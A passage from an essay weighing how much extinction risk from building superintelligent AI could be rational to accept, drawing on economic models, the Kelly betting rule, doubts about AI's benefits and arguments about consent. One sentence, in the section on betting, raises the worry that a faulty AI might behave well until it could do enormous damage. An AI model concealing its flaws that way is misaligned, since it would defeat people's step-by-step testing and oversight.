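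When research is slower, even humanity's guardian should accept more risk. If the risk falls by only 2 percent a year, the guardian should launch when it reaches about 3.7 percent. Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, since they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

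For anyone who counts future people, it also matters whether a catastrophe leaves survivors. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. On his view, someone could accept a considerable risk of ordinary nuclear war for the sake of progress, but almost no risk of a weapon that would kill everyone.

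In Jones's model, caring more about the future can justify either less risk or more, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a permanently faster-growing population. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

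These results assume that people either take the gamble now or never get the longer lives. If people could get longer lives later at less risk, the delay would leave most of the future unaffected. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years. A century is one ten-thousandth of that time, so waiting a century is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. But people alive today would lose a great deal from the same delay, and no calculation can determine how much their loss should count against a benefit to people who do not exist yet.

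### Never betting everything

In 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander used a rule from gambling to explain why some technologies need more caution than others. In a simple case, a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin once a day and guesses correctly three times in four. A correct guess doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it, so each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average. Staking everything every day gives the highest average return, but a single mistake leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 percent.

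The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the share of their money that people should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run:

share = q − (1 − q)/b

Here q is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. For this coin, q is 0.75 and b is 1, so the rule gives a stake of half. The table shows the results over 20 days.

| Share staked each day | Average result | Result with 15 correct guesses | Chance of losing everything |
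|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10,500 | $6,700 | 0% |
| 50% | $86,700 | $13,700 | 0% |
| 75% | $584,000 | $4,300 | 0% |
| 100% | $3.3 million | $0 | 99.7% |

The gambler should expect fifteen correct guesses, and staking half does best with that many. Staking everything has by far the highest average payoff, but all of it comes from the 1 case in 315 where every guess is correct.

Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets. He agrees with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the campaigners who made nuclear power slow and expensive did serious harm, because countries burned more coal and gas instead. With more reactors there might have been another Chernobyl or two, but people would have recovered and had cleaner air. Technologies that could kill everyone are different because people could not recover from even one failure. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power,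 each with an even chance of going well, they would have some disasters and a great many benefits. With the same odds, but where any failure would kill everyone, their chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

Those odds are only an illustration, and smaller risks make survival much more likely. Ten gambles with a 1 percent chance of extinction leave a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, and ten with a 5 percent chance leave 60 percent. Risks can also accumulate in the simple gamble described earlier. With a curvature of 1, people who took the largest acceptable risk for each of ten successive tenfold increases in wealth would have only a 21 percent chance of surviving. With a curvature of 2, their total chance of extinction would never exceed 14 percent, however many gambles they took.

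The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximizes expected welfare for people whose welfare rises with the logarithm of their money. Someone who valued the millionth dollar as much as the first ought to stake everything every day, but hardly anyone values money that way.

The Kelly rule uses a logarithm, as does the curvature of 1 that justified the most risk in the first table, but the two give the worst outcome different values. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the Kelly rule, having no money is infinitely bad, and no prize is large enough to justify staking everything. In the gamble with lives, death has a value of zero, which is only 6 below the present. Applied literally to extinction, the Kelly rule would forbid even a one in a trillion risk. Alexander doesn't go that far. He says that the first vaccination had some minute chance of producing a disease that killed everyone,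 and that people were still right to try it.

Another objection is that people can approach a dangerous technology in steps. They can build a weak system, see how it behaves, and build a stronger one if it behaves well, so that most of the bets are small. This is good advice as long as failures show up while they are still small. Alexander worries that a faulty AI might behave well until it could do enormous damage, in which case people would have learned little from the earlier bets about the last one.

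Unlike a gambler, people also cannot simply stop betting. If one country refuses to build something, another may build it with less care, and refusing to build anything leaves humanity exposed to plagues and asteroids. Alexander accepts part of this, since he thinks it would be depressing if people never built AI and died of something else a century or two later. His argument implies that people should look hard for ways to risk less, and should want much better odds when they cannot.

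### Whether the prize is real

All of these calculations assume that success would bring benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, disputes that assumption. It mainly argues against the idea that companies should build data centres as fast as possible, even if that worsens climate change, because a superintelligence will then solve the problem.

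According to the paper, there are many kinds of intelligence, and a system can be far better than humans at one without having the others. Bats and chimpanzees, for example, are each clever in ways that suit their own lives. A machine that was best at everything might need too much time and computing power to help with urgent problems, and a more limited one might lack the ability a problem required. Climate change and poverty are also hard to solve partly because billions of people and their governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence would need a plan that worked, that people found morally acceptable, and that they could carry out in time, and there may be no such plan.

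The history of the atomic bomb supports the point about coordination, since the plan for controlling uranium was ready within a year of Hiroshima but governments rejected it. The argument works less well against Bostrom, whose case depends on medicine, because a cure for Alzheimer's disease would not require rival governments to trust each other. The paper's reasons for doubting that superintelligence is possible also look weaker after the progress of the past two years, though that progress doesn't show that superintelligence would let people live for centuries.

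Doubt about the benefits is easy to add to the calculation. Let s be the chance that the promised benefits arrive if nobody dies. If they don't arrive, life stays as it is. The gamble is then worth taking when

(1 − p) × [s × new welfare + (1 − s) × present welfare] > present welfare

With a tenfold rise in consumption and a curvature of 1, the highest acceptable p falls from 28 percent to 16 percent if s is one half, and to less than 4 percent if s is one tenth. The same doubt affects Bostrom's first calculation much less. With a 10 percent chance of living for 1,400 years, the limit is still 77 percent, and even with a 1 percent chance it is 25 percent. A benefit that large can justify almost any risk, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation. With a discount of 3 percent a year, a 10 percent chance of that lifespan would justify a risk of only about 7 percent.

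Estimates of the benefits and the danger should also assume the same level of AI capability. Jones notes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. If the systems disappoint, they will probably be less dangerous too.

### Who agreed to it

Haggstrom's most serious complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it does not mention consent. A heart patient can refuse a risky operation, but a few people building superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including those who had said no. Haggstrom is 58 and would presumably gain from longer life, but he suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question was mad. Bostrom's arithmetic might persuade some of them, but it would not give anybody permission to go ahead without asking.

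Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be far more than anyone has asked for so far. But if 60 percent agreed, more than 3 billion people would still face a risk they had rejected, and young children and future generations would have had no vote.

Refusing the gamble also affects people who did not agree to refuse it. An 80-year-old who would gladly take a 20 percent risk for the chance of another century may die while younger people wait for better odds. Supporters of delay ought to admit that this is a real loss. But denying someone a possible cure is different from killing them in an attempt to cure someone else. Doctors may not operate on an unwilling person to save a willing one, even if the operation would probably benefit both.

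Nobody can ask permission for every risk they impose on others. An ambulance driver who speeds through a red light endangers pedestrians to save a patient, and nearly everyone accepts this because the danger to each pedestrian is tiny and anyone might need an ambulance. The same reasoning could justify a very small risk of extinction for a benefit that everybody shared. It is much harder to apply to a risk of 5 or 10 percent, especially when the people deciding would also get most of the money and fame.

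The builders of the atomic bomb faced a small version of this question. In 1942 some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago, told her he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, said there had never been any chance of it. With about 2.3 billion people alive, Compton's limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day, so he seems to have thought that killing everyone was much worse than the number of deaths alone would suggest. But he and his colleagues decided in secret, and hardly any of those 2.3 billion people knew about the possible risk.
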